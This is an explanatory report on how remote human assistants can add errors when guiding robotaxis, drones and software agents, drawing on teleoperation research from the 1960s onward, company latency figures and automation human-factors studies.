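# Failure modes when remote human assistants direct otherwise autonomous AI agents

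## What remote assistants do, and how they can add errors

Remote assistance is information or advice that a distant person gives to a machine while the machine carries out the task itself. Driverless taxis rely on it. When a taxi cannot determine whether a lane is closed, it sends camera images and a question to an office, which may be in another state or country, and someone there answers. Some drones also use remote assistance, as do many software agents, which are programs built on language models that take actions on a computer, such as editing code or filling in web forms. In this report, "operator" means the distant person, whether that is a drone pilot, a robotaxi company's employee or the user of a software agent.

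SAE International, the engineering body whose vocabulary the car industry uses, defines remote assistance as the "event-driven provision, by a remotely located human, of information or advice" to a driverless vehicle that has met a situation it cannot manage. Under remote control, by contrast, the operator drives or operates the machine directly; for road vehicles this is usually called remote driving. Assistance at the robotaxi company Waymo is event-driven in that assistants do not watch the cars continuously and respond only when a car sends a request. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the fleet had reached 4,488 by the end of November.

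An exchange begins with an escalation, in which the system decides to put a question or a choice to a person. Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, tested a prototype control desk at the German Aerospace Center. When the simulated shuttle stops, a request appears on one of the desk's seven screens. The operator clicks to accept it, looks at the video, a map and the vehicle's technical state, and sends back a decision. The vehicle carries out the decision and resumes driving on its own. While it waits for an answer, it needs a fallback state, which is what a system does when it cannot continue or gets no answer, such as stopping, holding its position or undoing its last step.

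### Five kinds of intervention

An intervention is any act by the operator that changes what the system does. Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* sorts the jobs people do around such systems largely by whether the machine or the person must detect a problem. A decider responds when the machine detects a problem and requests help. A supervisor must detect the problem and step in, which is a much harder job to do from a distance.

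The narrowest way a remote assistant can intervene is to answer a question, such as whether a robotaxi is facing a red or green light, or which of two designs a coding agent's user wants. The system still decides what to do with the answer. Such questions are common. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports on a sample of 500,000 turns of the company's programming agent, Claude Code. Of the agent's stops, 35% offered the user a choice between approaches and another 13% sought to clarify a vague request.

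With an approval, the system proposes a step and waits for permission. May Mobility told the US Senate in a March 2026 letter that its remote staff approve driving choices that would take a shuttle outside its pre-approved behaviour. Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action. The operator can refuse, but the system chooses what to propose and how to describe it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe two weaknesses of this arrangement in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. Users who have lost interest approve without reading, and an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval.

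Operators interrupt a system on their own initiative, not at its request. For example, a remote supervisor might stop a delivery robot that is heading for a trench, or a user might halt a shopping agent because it chose the wrong size. The system has authority until that moment and loses it without warning, often with work half done. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) divides such mid-task changes by users of web agents into additions, revisions and retractions. According to Anthropic, people new to Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%.

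An override is a command that switches off or outranks one of the system's rules or protections. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman says one of the assistants' tasks is deciding when a car may break normal traffic rules, for instance by entering the oncoming lane to get around an obstruction. The software equivalent is the setting that lets Claude Code run without asking for approval. Newer users chose it in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience chose it in more than 40%. After an override, the system continues the task without a protection that may also have covered dangers the operator did not have in mind.

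Finally, the operator can take over. Tesla allows its remote staff to drive a robotaxi as a last resort. They can begin only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they cannot exceed 10 mph, according to Tesla's letter in the same Senate correspondence. With a web agent, the user takes over by doing the clicking. The operator then has full authority. The transfer of control is the moment when authority passes between system and person, or between two control stations. Operators do not always hand control back. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) recorded 20 people working with a web agent across 400 sessions. One group of users stepped in late and tended to finish the job themselves, while another made short corrections early and consistently returned control.

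### Who decides when the machine asks

The companies say that the machine stays in charge when a remote assistant answers it. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, told Senator Edward Markey that its trucks act on a suggestion only if and when they can find a way to do so safely. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, records similar assurances from all seven companies that Markey questioned.

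Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks the distinction between a driver and a remote assistant is largely a matter of job titles. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, he imagines a streetcar driver who misreads a red light as green and causes a crash. He then moves the driver to a distant office and replaces the pedals with buttons marked "stop" and "go". Next, software takes over the easy lights and connects the driver only when it cannot identify the colour. Finally, the company renames the driver an assistant and changes nothing else. The driver was responsible at the start, and Koopman can find no step that removed that responsibility.

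An autonomous car can reject advice, but only some kinds. It can compare a suggested path with what its sensors detect. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist was about to enter the path. The car cannot as easily check the answer to a question that its own perception failed to settle. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the US accident investigator's preliminary account, reports that in Austin, Texas, in January 2026, a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus drove on after an assistant wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. When an assistant answers a factual question, the assistant can therefore make the decision in practice, even where the system formally makes it. This supports the position of MITRE (2025), a US non-profit research organisation, that companies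 should treat remote assistance as safety-critical until there is enough evidence that it is not.

### Two tests for an interaction error

An interaction error arises from the exchange between a person and a system, and neither would have made it doing the whole task alone. To count as an interaction error in the strict sense, a mishap must pass two tests. It passes the system-alone test if the system would not have erred without intervention, and the on-the-spot test if a competent person doing the whole task on site would not have erred.

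Suppose a robotaxi has stopped at a traffic signal with the sun low behind the signal. The remote assistant, looking at washed-out video, says the light is green when it is red, and the car goes. Without the assistant, the car would have stayed stopped, so the mishap passes the system-alone test. It also passes the on-the-spot test, because a driver in the seat would have shaded their eyes and seen the red light. If the glare would have fooled the driver too, the mishap passes only the system-alone test. If the car had already classified the light as green and the assistant merely agreed, it passes only the on-the-spot test, and it is a machine error that a person failed to catch.

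Real cases often pass only one of the two tests. Feng and colleagues point out that involving a user in material too complex for them to follow may introduce errors the agent would have avoided. Such an error passes the system-alone test, but the user would presumably have done no better with the whole task on their own.

Both tests depend on what would have happened in a situation that did not occur, so their results are often only probable. The system-alone test also depends on the fallback state. A car that waits indefinitely when it gets no answer will never run the red light, but it may block an ambulance, and the test is meaningful only after we decide whether that counts as an error. Both tests apply to every accident and experiment in the following sections.

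### When help does net harm

Help can remove some errors while creating others, as an invented example shows. Suppose a system meets 10,000 situations and, acting alone, would make errors in 100 of them. It asks for help in 300, including 80 of those 100. The operator gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and the system follows every answer.

| Situations | Number | Errors, system alone | Errors, with help |
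|---|---|---|---|
| Not escalated, system right | 9,680 | 0 | 0 |
| Not escalated, system wrong | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Escalated, system would have been wrong | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| Escalated, system would have been right | 220 | 0 | 22 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 50 |

Help halved the errors to 50, but 22 of those are new errors, in situations the system would have got right if it had not asked for help. All 22 pass the system-alone test. How many also pass the on-the-spot test depends on how a person at the scene would have done, and the table doesn't include that information.

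Suppose the system escalates *E* situations and would have got a share *s* of them wrong, while the operator gets a share *w* of them wrong. Another *M* errors never reach the operator. The total is then *M* + *sE* errors without help and *M* + *wE* with it, so help does net harm whenever the operator is worse than the system on the cases it escalates (*w* > *s*). Here *s* is 80 out of 300, or about 27%.

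A more cautious system, which asks for help more often, has a lower break-even point. If it escalated 800 situations and caught the same 80 errors, *s* would fall to 10%, and an operator who is wrong 10% of the time would bring no benefit. Waymo's cars send requests even in some situations where they could confidently proceed, which Waymo's letter presents as a helpful redundancy. By this arithmetic, these requests mostly add chances for a wrong answer, unless the car drops the question in time. Waymo says that its cars settle the vast majority of requests before an answer arrives. Better software also lowers the break-even point. If it would have erred in only 30 of the original 300 situations, an operator who is wrong 10% of the time would go from being a clear help to breaking even.

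The assumption that the system follows every answer is pessimistic. Suppose instead that the system discards half of the wrong answers and does what it would have done alone. This removes 11 of the 22 new errors but none of the 8 uncorrected ones, because in those situations the system's own choice was also wrong. The total falls from 50 to 39, provided that the system never discards a right answer.

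The model also gives every error the same weight, which no real operation would do, because a collision is far worse than a needless stop. Outsiders cannot replace the model's invented numbers with real ones because every company refused to tell Markey's office how often its assistants intervene.

### Why the escalated cases are the hard ones

Here, *w* should be the operator's error rate on escalated cases, which is likely to be higher than the rate on ordinary ones. An operator might misjudge 3% of everyday street scenes but 20% of the scenes a robotaxi sends. At 20%, the 300 requests in the example would reduce the total number of errors from 100 to 80, and 44 of those 80 would be new.

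The most obvious reason remote assistants can add errors is that the system handles the easy cases itself and passes on the ones it can't, and the operator often has to work from the same images. In one of Schrank and colleagues' scenarios, the shuttle stopped for a puddle because the water reflected the surrounding buildings, and the operator had to decide whether it could continue by looking at the puddle through the shuttle's own cameras.

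A remote view also weakens situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. The cameras, network and screen can each distort the scene. Someone who has driven down the street for the past minute knows that the van ahead has its hazard lights on and that the children came out of the school on the left, but a remote assistant joins without that context.

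Remote help also takes time. Latency is the time a signal takes to travel between system and operator. Companies usually quote it one way, but a question and its answer need a round trip. Waymo gives median one-way figures of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. The operator's own thinking usually takes far longer. In the German study, 34 engineers with a few minutes' practice and no extra workload needed about 7 seconds to accept a request, then on average 33 seconds to clear the shuttle past the puddle or 51 seconds to plot a path around a parked vehicle. Trained staff are surely faster, and Waymo speaks of "a matter of seconds" for the whole exchange. Even in a few seconds, an answer that was right for the situation shown to the operator can become wrong before the system acts on it. An operator who hurries to avoid that has less time to understand the scene.

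None of this evidence includes a measured error rate. The German study timed its participants and asked them how aware they felt, but its performance measures did not include wrong decisions about the vehicle. In its letter, Waymo says it scores its assistants on correctness but does not give the scores. For robotaxis at least, the case for a higher *w* on escalated questions rests on reasoning and individual incidents.

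Remote assistance can introduce errors in six main ways. Delay can make a correct answer out of date. An operator who lacks context can answer the question on the screen correctly and still misjudge the wider situation. When control passes between stations with mismatched settings, the receiving station can issue a command nobody intended, as happened before a US border-surveillance drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona, in 2006. Overriding a protection to stop a nuisance also exposes the system to other dangers. An operator can become overloaded when several systems need help at once, or when one asks so often that the operator stops reading the questions. Finally, a system can keep acting on an answer after its own sensors have begun to show something different.

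## From the 1960s: control through a delayed signal

Engineers began to measure the effects of delay on remote work in the early 1960s, when they expected to operate machines on the Moon from Earth. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so an operator sees the result of a command at least 2.6 seconds after giving it. Relay satellites increase the delay to five or six seconds. Some engineers assumed that nobody could handle objects under such a delay.

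### Move and wait

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how much longer a simple handling task took when a delay separated the operator from the mechanical hand. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, studied more complex tasks, using a basic manipulator that could move in two directions and grasp. People could do the work, but slowly. Without instruction, most of them adopted a strategy Ferrell called "move-and-wait", in which they made one movement without feedback, stopped until the picture caught up, and then made the next.

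This behaviour was so regular that Ferrell could use measurements made without delay to predict how long a delayed task would take. The predicted time is roughly *T* = *T*₀ + *ND*, where *T*₀ is the time the task takes with a live picture, *N* is the number of waits and *D* is the round-trip delay. For example, a five-second task that needs 12 waits takes about 47 seconds when the delay is 3.5 seconds.

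*Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) tested whether this held for an arm that could copy the full movements of a human arm and hand. Black ran one video tape through two recorders about 26 inches apart, so that the second played each picture 3.5 seconds after the first recorded it. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from hole to hole and lowered a plate over a peg. The tasks took about ten times as long as with a live picture, and each wait added slightly more time than the delay itself. The delay slowed precise work most. A smaller hole in the plate made little difference to the time taken with a live picture, but made the job significantly slower under delay.

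Waiting also caused errors. The operators had to hold the control still for 3.5 seconds at a time, and even their breathing could push it out of position. They also felt nothing through the control, so they sometimes pressed the jaws hard against the table without noticing contact that a person there would have felt immediately. The arm could then stay jammed for several rounds of moving and waiting.

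### Why continuous correction overshoots

Suppose an operator wants to move a remote hand 100 mm and, once a second, moves it by half the distance that still seems to remain. With a live picture, the hand settles on the target within a few seconds. Now suppose the picture is three seconds old:

| Second | Hand, with live picture (mm) | Hand, with delayed picture (mm) | Hand as the delayed picture shows it (mm) |
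|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 75 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 88 | 150 | 0 |
| 5 | 97 | 225 | 100 |
| 8 | 100 | 150 | 225 |
| 10 | 100 | 25 | 200 |
| 12 | 100 | −50 | 88 |

For the first three seconds the screen still shows the hand in its starting position, so the operator keeps adding 50 mm. When the screen shows the hand on the target, the real hand is 125 mm past it. The operator then sees the overshoot and pulls back for too long for the same reason, leaving the hand 150 mm short of the target. Each correction would be sensible if the picture were live, but because of the delay the next one takes the hand 178 mm past the target.

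Smaller corrections help. In this example, the swings die out if the operator never corrects more than about 45% of the visible gap at a time, although the hand then takes a long time to settle. Moving and then waiting eliminates the swings, because the operator gives no new command until the picture shows the effect of every earlier one.

Delayed force feedback causes the same trouble as delayed vision. Sheridan notes in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that theory and experiment both rule out continuous force feedback to the hand on the control, because the delayed force makes the movement unstable.

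### Supervisory control

The other solution is to let the machine make the fast corrections itself. Under supervisory control, a person sets goals and limits, and a computer at the remote end pursues the goals within those limits, using its own sensors. The machine can then sense and correct without any transmission delay. The person still directs it, but through a slower loop that can tolerate a few seconds between instruction and result.

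McCandlish (1966), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, simulated a pair of fingers, a block and a hole on a computer screen at MIT. Operators could steer the fingers with knobs or start one of three automatic routines, which picked up the block, found the hole, or lowered the block and let go. A running routine ignored the knobs and relied on simulated touch sensors. It returned control when it finished, but the operator could switch it off sooner. The routines had some advantages when the task was hard to do by direct control. At the Stanford Research Institute, Hill and Bliss, in *A Computer Assisted Teleoperator Control Station With Tactile Feedback*, found that computer assistance had an advantage both with and without delay.

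McCandlish wanted the human to change from an "operator" to a "supervisor", whose machine would carry out instructions when it could and request further ones when it could not. Robotaxi companies set up offices to handle this kind of escalation some sixty years later.

Sheridan wrote that operators need simulations to compensate for delay only when they control a machine directly, not when they supervise it. This was surely right for the MIT tasks, because a block stays where it is while the operator waits. Supervisory control stops delay from causing overshoot, but when the scene includes something that moves on its own, such as a cyclist, an instruction can still arrive after the situation has changed.

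### Drones flown by satellite

The problem returned with military drones, though the delays were shorter. A communications satellite in geostationary orbit is about 36,000 km up, so a command relayed through it from the ground to an aircraft takes at least 0.24 seconds to arrive. The video showing the result takes as long to return, so the round trip is nearly half a second, not counting the time needed to compress, encrypt and decode the video. The total for the US Predator was usually more than a second.

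The delay hardly matters in cruise, because an autopilot keeps the aircraft level and the pilot sends a new heading or altitude only now and then. It matters in a hand-flown landing, because the pilot corrects height, speed and bank continuously in the last few seconds. An aircraft landing at 75 knots covers about 39 m every second, and a pilot who corrects against an old picture can set up the same growing swings as the operator in the table. The US Air Force therefore stationed crews near the runway to handle takeoff and landing over a direct radio link with very little delay, while a crew on another continent flew the rest of the mission by satellite. This got around the delay but required at least two transfers of control on every flight.

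### Remote driving

Leslie, Bennigson and Kahn (1966), in *Predictor Aided Tracking in a System with Time Delay*, asked 30 people to steer a course at between 2 and 5 mph while their commands took 2.6 seconds to have any effect. They wanted to show the value of a predictor, which displays where the vehicle will be when the delayed commands reach it. A vehicle at 5 mph travels 5.8 m in 2.6 seconds, and a car at 30 mph travels 6.7 m in half a second. A car driven remotely through a city at 30 mph with a half-second delay therefore goes slightly farther before a correction shows on the screen than a vehicle driven on the Moon at 5 mph from Earth with a 2.6-second delay.

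The best-known latency threshold for remote driving is now old, dating from 2019, and comes from a simulator study with 28 participants. Latency worsened both their driving and their experience of the task. *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks* (Neumeier, 2019) gives 300 milliseconds as the tolerable latency, based on a user study, and lists 250 milliseconds as the maximum for a working system. Measurements over about 5,200 km of driving showed that mobile networks varied too much for remote driving to be usable at all times.

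Evidence from real streets is newer but less informative about latency. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) followed 25 trainee remote drivers in Las Vegas over 14,292 km. A safety driver in the car took over 183 times because of the trainee's own mistake, about once every 78 km. In 104 of these cases, the most common severity level, the mistake would have forced other road users to react without an emergency manoeuvre, or would have broken a minor traffic rule. Only two mistakes carried a significant chance of damage to the car. The rate of these takeovers dropped steeply over a trainee's first 400 km.

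Each takeover is fairly good evidence that a competent person in the car would have avoided the error, because the person who took over did avoid it. But delay may not have caused the errors. Of 19 remote drivers surveyed, 11 called braking a challenge, and they mainly blamed the missing feel of the pedal and car and the difficulty of judging distance and speed on a screen. The drivers' station displayed the latency, but the study did not compare takeovers at different delays, and it had no control group of ordinary drivers on the same roads. One experienced remote driver described lifting off the accelerator "a few meters before I think I even have to brake", which would help whether or not delay was the cause.

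Move and wait has since reappeared in road vehicles in two forms. Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) add an "act-and-wait" controller to a remote driver's commands to keep the vehicle stable. According to *Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović and Diermeyer, 2023), early researchers turned to remote assistance largely because of network delay. In that early work, operators sent the vehicle a path to follow instead of steering it. This worked better over a bad connection, but it put operators under pressure and often made the vehicle stop and go, much as Ferrell's operators had moved and waited.

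### The latencies that companies report

Senator Edward J. Markey's office also asked the seven companies for the average and worst-case latency between their vehicles and remote assistants. The figures below are one-way.

| Company | Typical latency (ms) | Worst case (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 | not listed |
| Waymo, overseas centres | 250 | not listed |
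| Nuro | 200 | not listed |
| Motional | 300 to the operator, 80 back | not listed |
| Zoox | not listed | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | none given | none given |

Waymo gives its figures as medians, so about half of its signals take longer. In Motional's system, information takes almost four times as long to reach the operator as the reply takes to return, so doubling a one-way latency is not a reliable way to estimate a round trip.

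Markey's office points out that no research or federal standard has established what latency makes remote assistance dangerous, and that each company has in effect set its own limit. It cites 300 milliseconds as dangerous for remote driving, but that threshold is a poor standard for judging the figures in the table. A remote driver experiences the full delay between turning the wheel and seeing the view turn. If the 300 milliseconds refers to that full delay, Waymo's US link already reaches the threshold and its overseas link exceeds it by two-thirds. But Waymo's assistants don't steer, so we can't judge from either result whether their advice is safe.

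More research on steering will not settle this. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), for instance, also studied driving, using a simulator to test 25 people with 100 or 300 milliseconds of added latency and two levels of video quality. An equivalent experiment on assistance would vary the delay before an answer arrives and count how often the answer is wrong by the time it does.

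### How old an answer is when it arrives

The companies argue that advice tolerates latency because the vehicle handles everything that needs a split-second reaction. In *Guiding, not Driving*, Tener and Lanir (2025) list overcoming the "latency barrier" among the advantages of high-level commands such as "bypass from left". Their test doesn't bear on this claim, because the 14 experienced remote operators used a prototype made of still screens and no vehicle moved. The argument is sound for steering, though, and it is the same one that led to supervisory control. An assistant who sends one instruction and lets the car carry it out cannot cause the swings that a remote driver can.

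Critics worry instead that answers will be out of date by the time the system acts on them. The delay includes the time the picture takes to reach the operator, the time the operator takes to respond, and the time the reply takes to return. Waymo's overseas figure implies a round trip of 0.5 seconds if both directions are equally slow, and a car at 30 mph covers about 6.7 m in that time. It covers about 67 m while an operator thinks for five seconds.

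While a car is stopped waiting for a remote assistant, everyone around it keeps moving. In those five seconds, a pedestrian walks about 7 m, enough to cross two lanes, and a cyclist at 15 mph covers 34 m.

Most of the delay therefore comes from the operator. In the overseas example, an answer can be based on a picture 5.5 seconds old, and the network adds only 0.5 seconds of that. Moving the operator to a US centre would save about 0.2 seconds. The full 5.5 seconds applies only if the operator decides from the first picture and doesn't look again. An operator who watches live video until the moment of clicking works from a picture about half a second old, plus their own reaction time, while one who decides early and then spends four seconds drawing a path on a map works from a much older picture. The quoted network latency would be the same in both cases.

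Zoox told Markey that if a remote worker's information is stale, its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". This is plausible when the car's sensors can detect the change, as when a cyclist enters a suggested path. But suppose the car asks whether a police officer is waving it through. The assistant sees the wave and answers yes, but before the answer arrives, the officer raises a hand to stop the car. If the car asked because it couldn't read the officer's gestures, it may not notice that the gesture has changed. If it goes, the mishap meets both tests for an interaction error, because the car alone would have stayed put and a driver in the seat would have seen the raised hand.

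The companies also say that a car will often pull over or stop if the connection becomes too slow. This doesn't help when the connection is fast but the human assistant takes too long to decide, and Markey's office adds that stopping safely depends on the car being able to reach a safe place without help. Software agents have the same problem when the situation changes before an approval arrives, even if the network delay is negligible.

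The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) has announced legislation that would set standards for latency between vehicles and remote assistants. In the overseas example, a cap on network latency would apply to less than a tenth of the possible delay between when the operator's picture is captured and when the car acts. A limit on that whole delay would also cover the operator's thinking time.

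## From the 1980s: stepping into a task the machine has been doing

Under supervisory control, the machine made the fast corrections, while a person set goals and dealt with whatever the machine could not. By the early 1980s, many chemical plants, power stations and airliners worked roughly this way. Their operators spent much of their time watching automatic controllers and took over when something went wrong.

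### What automation takes away

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator. The remaining tasks are rare and difficult, and the automation has removed two of the things a person needs to do them well.

One is practice. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. These skills fade without use, so someone who has only watched the automation for months may perform like a beginner when they take over. They may have to act, wait for the result and act again, as Ferrell's operators did, even though no signal delay forces them to. They also can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from misjudging their last action.

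The other is up-to-date knowledge of the process, which Bainbridge calls "working storage". It consists mostly of the predictions and decisions an operator has already made about what the process will do, rather than raw readings, and it takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act immediately has very little information to work from.

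The paper is a five-page argument that draws on earlier studies and reports no new experiment. Its two points don't apply equally to remote assistants. Lack of practice is probably a minor problem for them. In February 2026 Waymo had about 43 cars for each assistant on duty, so its assistants presumably answered requests throughout a shift. Bainbridge notes that frequent alarms give operators plenty of experience. Skill at remote work also seems to improve with practice. Remote drivers with more than 2,000 km of experience told Hans and Adamy that their driving had become more controlled as they came to understand the system.

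But an assistant starts each request with no working storage, because they were not watching the car that sent it. A street takes less time to understand than a chemical plant, but the assistant has seconds instead of a quarter of an hour.

Bainbridge's advice depended on how fast a failure develops. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If the process can be left alone for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening. If the failure takes only seconds, the process needs a reliable automatic response, and if nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Most robotaxi escalations fit the first case, because the car can stop and wait. According to Schrank and colleagues, German law requires that a remote operator's interventions never be time-critical. A drone in flight usually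 has no equivalent way to stop and wait.

### Out of the loop

In the 1990s, researchers began to measure what Bainbridge had described. Endsley's 1995 model of situation awareness divides it into three levels, each depending on the one before. Schrank and colleagues illustrate them with a pedestrian crossing in front of an automated vehicle. At the first level, the operator perceives the pedestrian. At the second, they understand that the pedestrian matters because the vehicle is supposed to continue along that lane. At the third, they predict a collision and tell the vehicle to change lanes.

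Someone who joins late can often reach the first level from a single image. Prediction usually needs movement and some history, which a single image doesn't contain.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave participants a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to give advice or make choices. They varied how much control participants kept. The system then failed, and participants had to continue without it. Poor situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and participants who had kept more control lost less awareness.

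Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who accepts a machine's choice of route can look at the map without weighing the alternatives, which they would have to do if they chose the route themselves. If this is right, showing supervisors more information will not fully solve the problem, because they may still have no reason to think about what they see.

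### Right for the wrong mode

Even an attentive and skilled person can make a mode error, which is an action that would be correct if the system were in a different state. When the system then does something the person did not expect, they experience an automation surprise. Sarter and Woods made both ideas familiar through their work on airline cockpits.

Endsley lists a possible mode error in the crash of an Airbus A320 on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. At an approach speed of 145 knots, an angle of 3.3 degrees is about 850 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended almost four times as fast as they intended. If this is what happened, the crew planned a sensible descent, but the autopilot accurately flew a different one because of a mode error that a pilot flying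 by hand could not have made.

Someone called in remotely is especially prone to mode errors because they did not see the mode change. For example, a user might leave a software agent working on a test copy of a database and return an hour later to a request to delete some old records. The user approves, not knowing that the agent has switched to the live database. Drone crews have made similar mistakes when one control station took over from another.

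### Does more automation make failures worse?

Bainbridge's argument implies that more automation improves results in normal operation but worsens them when the automation fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Onnasch, of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

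The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment once by how much was automated and once by how well people did, and treated conditions as tied unless they differed significantly. It then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if more automation always went with a higher performance rank and −1 if it always went with a lower one.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
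| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These averages support the trade-off, but they measure how consistent an effect is, not how large. A delay of two seconds and a complete loss of control could produce the same tau. The individual results vary a lot. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, tau was −0.84 for both situation awareness and performance after the failure. But in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a later experiment by Endsley and Kaber, awareness rose with automation (+0.60) and performance after a failure showed almost no trend (+0.03).

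The meta-analysis also looked separately at six experiments that compared automation that only provides information with automation that helps choose or carry out an action. The figures for these were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure, and the meta-analysis concluded that operators should stay involved in choosing actions. The −0.90 is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and members of the team behind the meta-analysis ran both.

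Critics have focused on who took part in the experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Only one of those four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a failure, and it found no effect. They also draw on an experiment of their own, which they had not originally planned as a test of the lumberjack effect. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) describes that experiment, in which licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full nuclear power plant simulator. With more automation, the crews' situation awareness increased and their handling of failures did not worsen.

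Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The automation under study, a computer system that guided the crews through procedures, never failed. Instead, a valve in the plant failed. They also objected that the awareness questions were about which plant readings were important, not what the readings were, and that with eight crews in each condition the experiment might have missed a real effect. The crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased.

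The objection about the valve is a good one. The experiment shows that experts can still handle a fault elsewhere while the automation is working, but not what they would do if the automation itself failed. So the lumberjack effect is reasonably well supported for students doing simple tasks and remains an open question for professionals, as Wickens and colleagues accept.

Applying these experiments to remote assistance also requires extrapolation. In the basic lumberjack case, the automation fails first and the person then recovers badly. This may pass the on-the-spot test for an interaction error, because someone who had been doing the whole task might have coped. But it fails the system-alone test, because the system had already gone wrong. By contrast, a robotaxi that stops and asks a question may not have made any error yet, and a bad answer can cause the first one.

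### Called in cold

The people in these experiments were present while the automation worked, but a remote assistant usually is not. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) argue in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* that the standard accounts of automated driving need revising because they leave out a person who is responsible for a vehicle without being in it.

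Such a person loses most of the physical signs that something is wrong. Merlin, in *Human Factors in Accidents Involving Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, quotes a pilot who said, "It was like I had lost four of my five senses." The pilot had one forward camera and could not hear the engine, feel the aircraft accelerate or smell a fuel leak. With a robotaxi, the missing signs might include a siren from behind or the bump of a wheel going over something.

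The assistant is left with a picture from the system's own sensors. Schrank (2026) notes that the usual view from the driver's position can hide relevant objects and distort distances and angles. Merlin adds that a limited data link may make colours harder to distinguish, which is a serious handicap when the assistant has to say whether a traffic light is red. If a lorry blocks the car's view of a junction, it blocks the assistant's view too, and the assistant can't lean forward to see around it.

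People looking at such a picture don't seem to work through Endsley's levels in order. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021), ten people watched eight videos of driving on different kinds of road and described aloud what was happening and what might happen next. They mixed explanation with prediction. A study of ten people describing videos can't establish how accurate remote assistants are, but the result suggests that a newcomer may form an expectation early and use it to interpret the rest of the scene. If the expectation is wrong, a few more seconds of looking may not correct it.

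### How long it takes to understand a scene

Most measurements come from people in a car that has been driving itself. Claims Journal (2017) reports an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. Those who had been busy with another task took longer. The range matters more than the average because a system that allows ten seconds will give a typical driver enough time, but not a slow one. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a report published on a UK government website, gives a similar range of 3 to 20 seconds across several studies.

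Large differences between drivers remain a central difficulty in deciding how much time cars should allow for a takeover, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a research review by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026). Research on ships suggests that a safe takeover takes about 20 seconds or more, but *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* points out that those estimates assume someone is already in the control room.

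These times measure when people take over, which may be before they understand what they are taking over. In one simulator experiment, few drivers could get past a hazard safely with two seconds' notice, while most could with five or eight. That sets a rough minimum for reacting to a single obvious hazard. Remote assistants usually have to judge an ambiguous scene, and the experiment didn't measure how long that takes.

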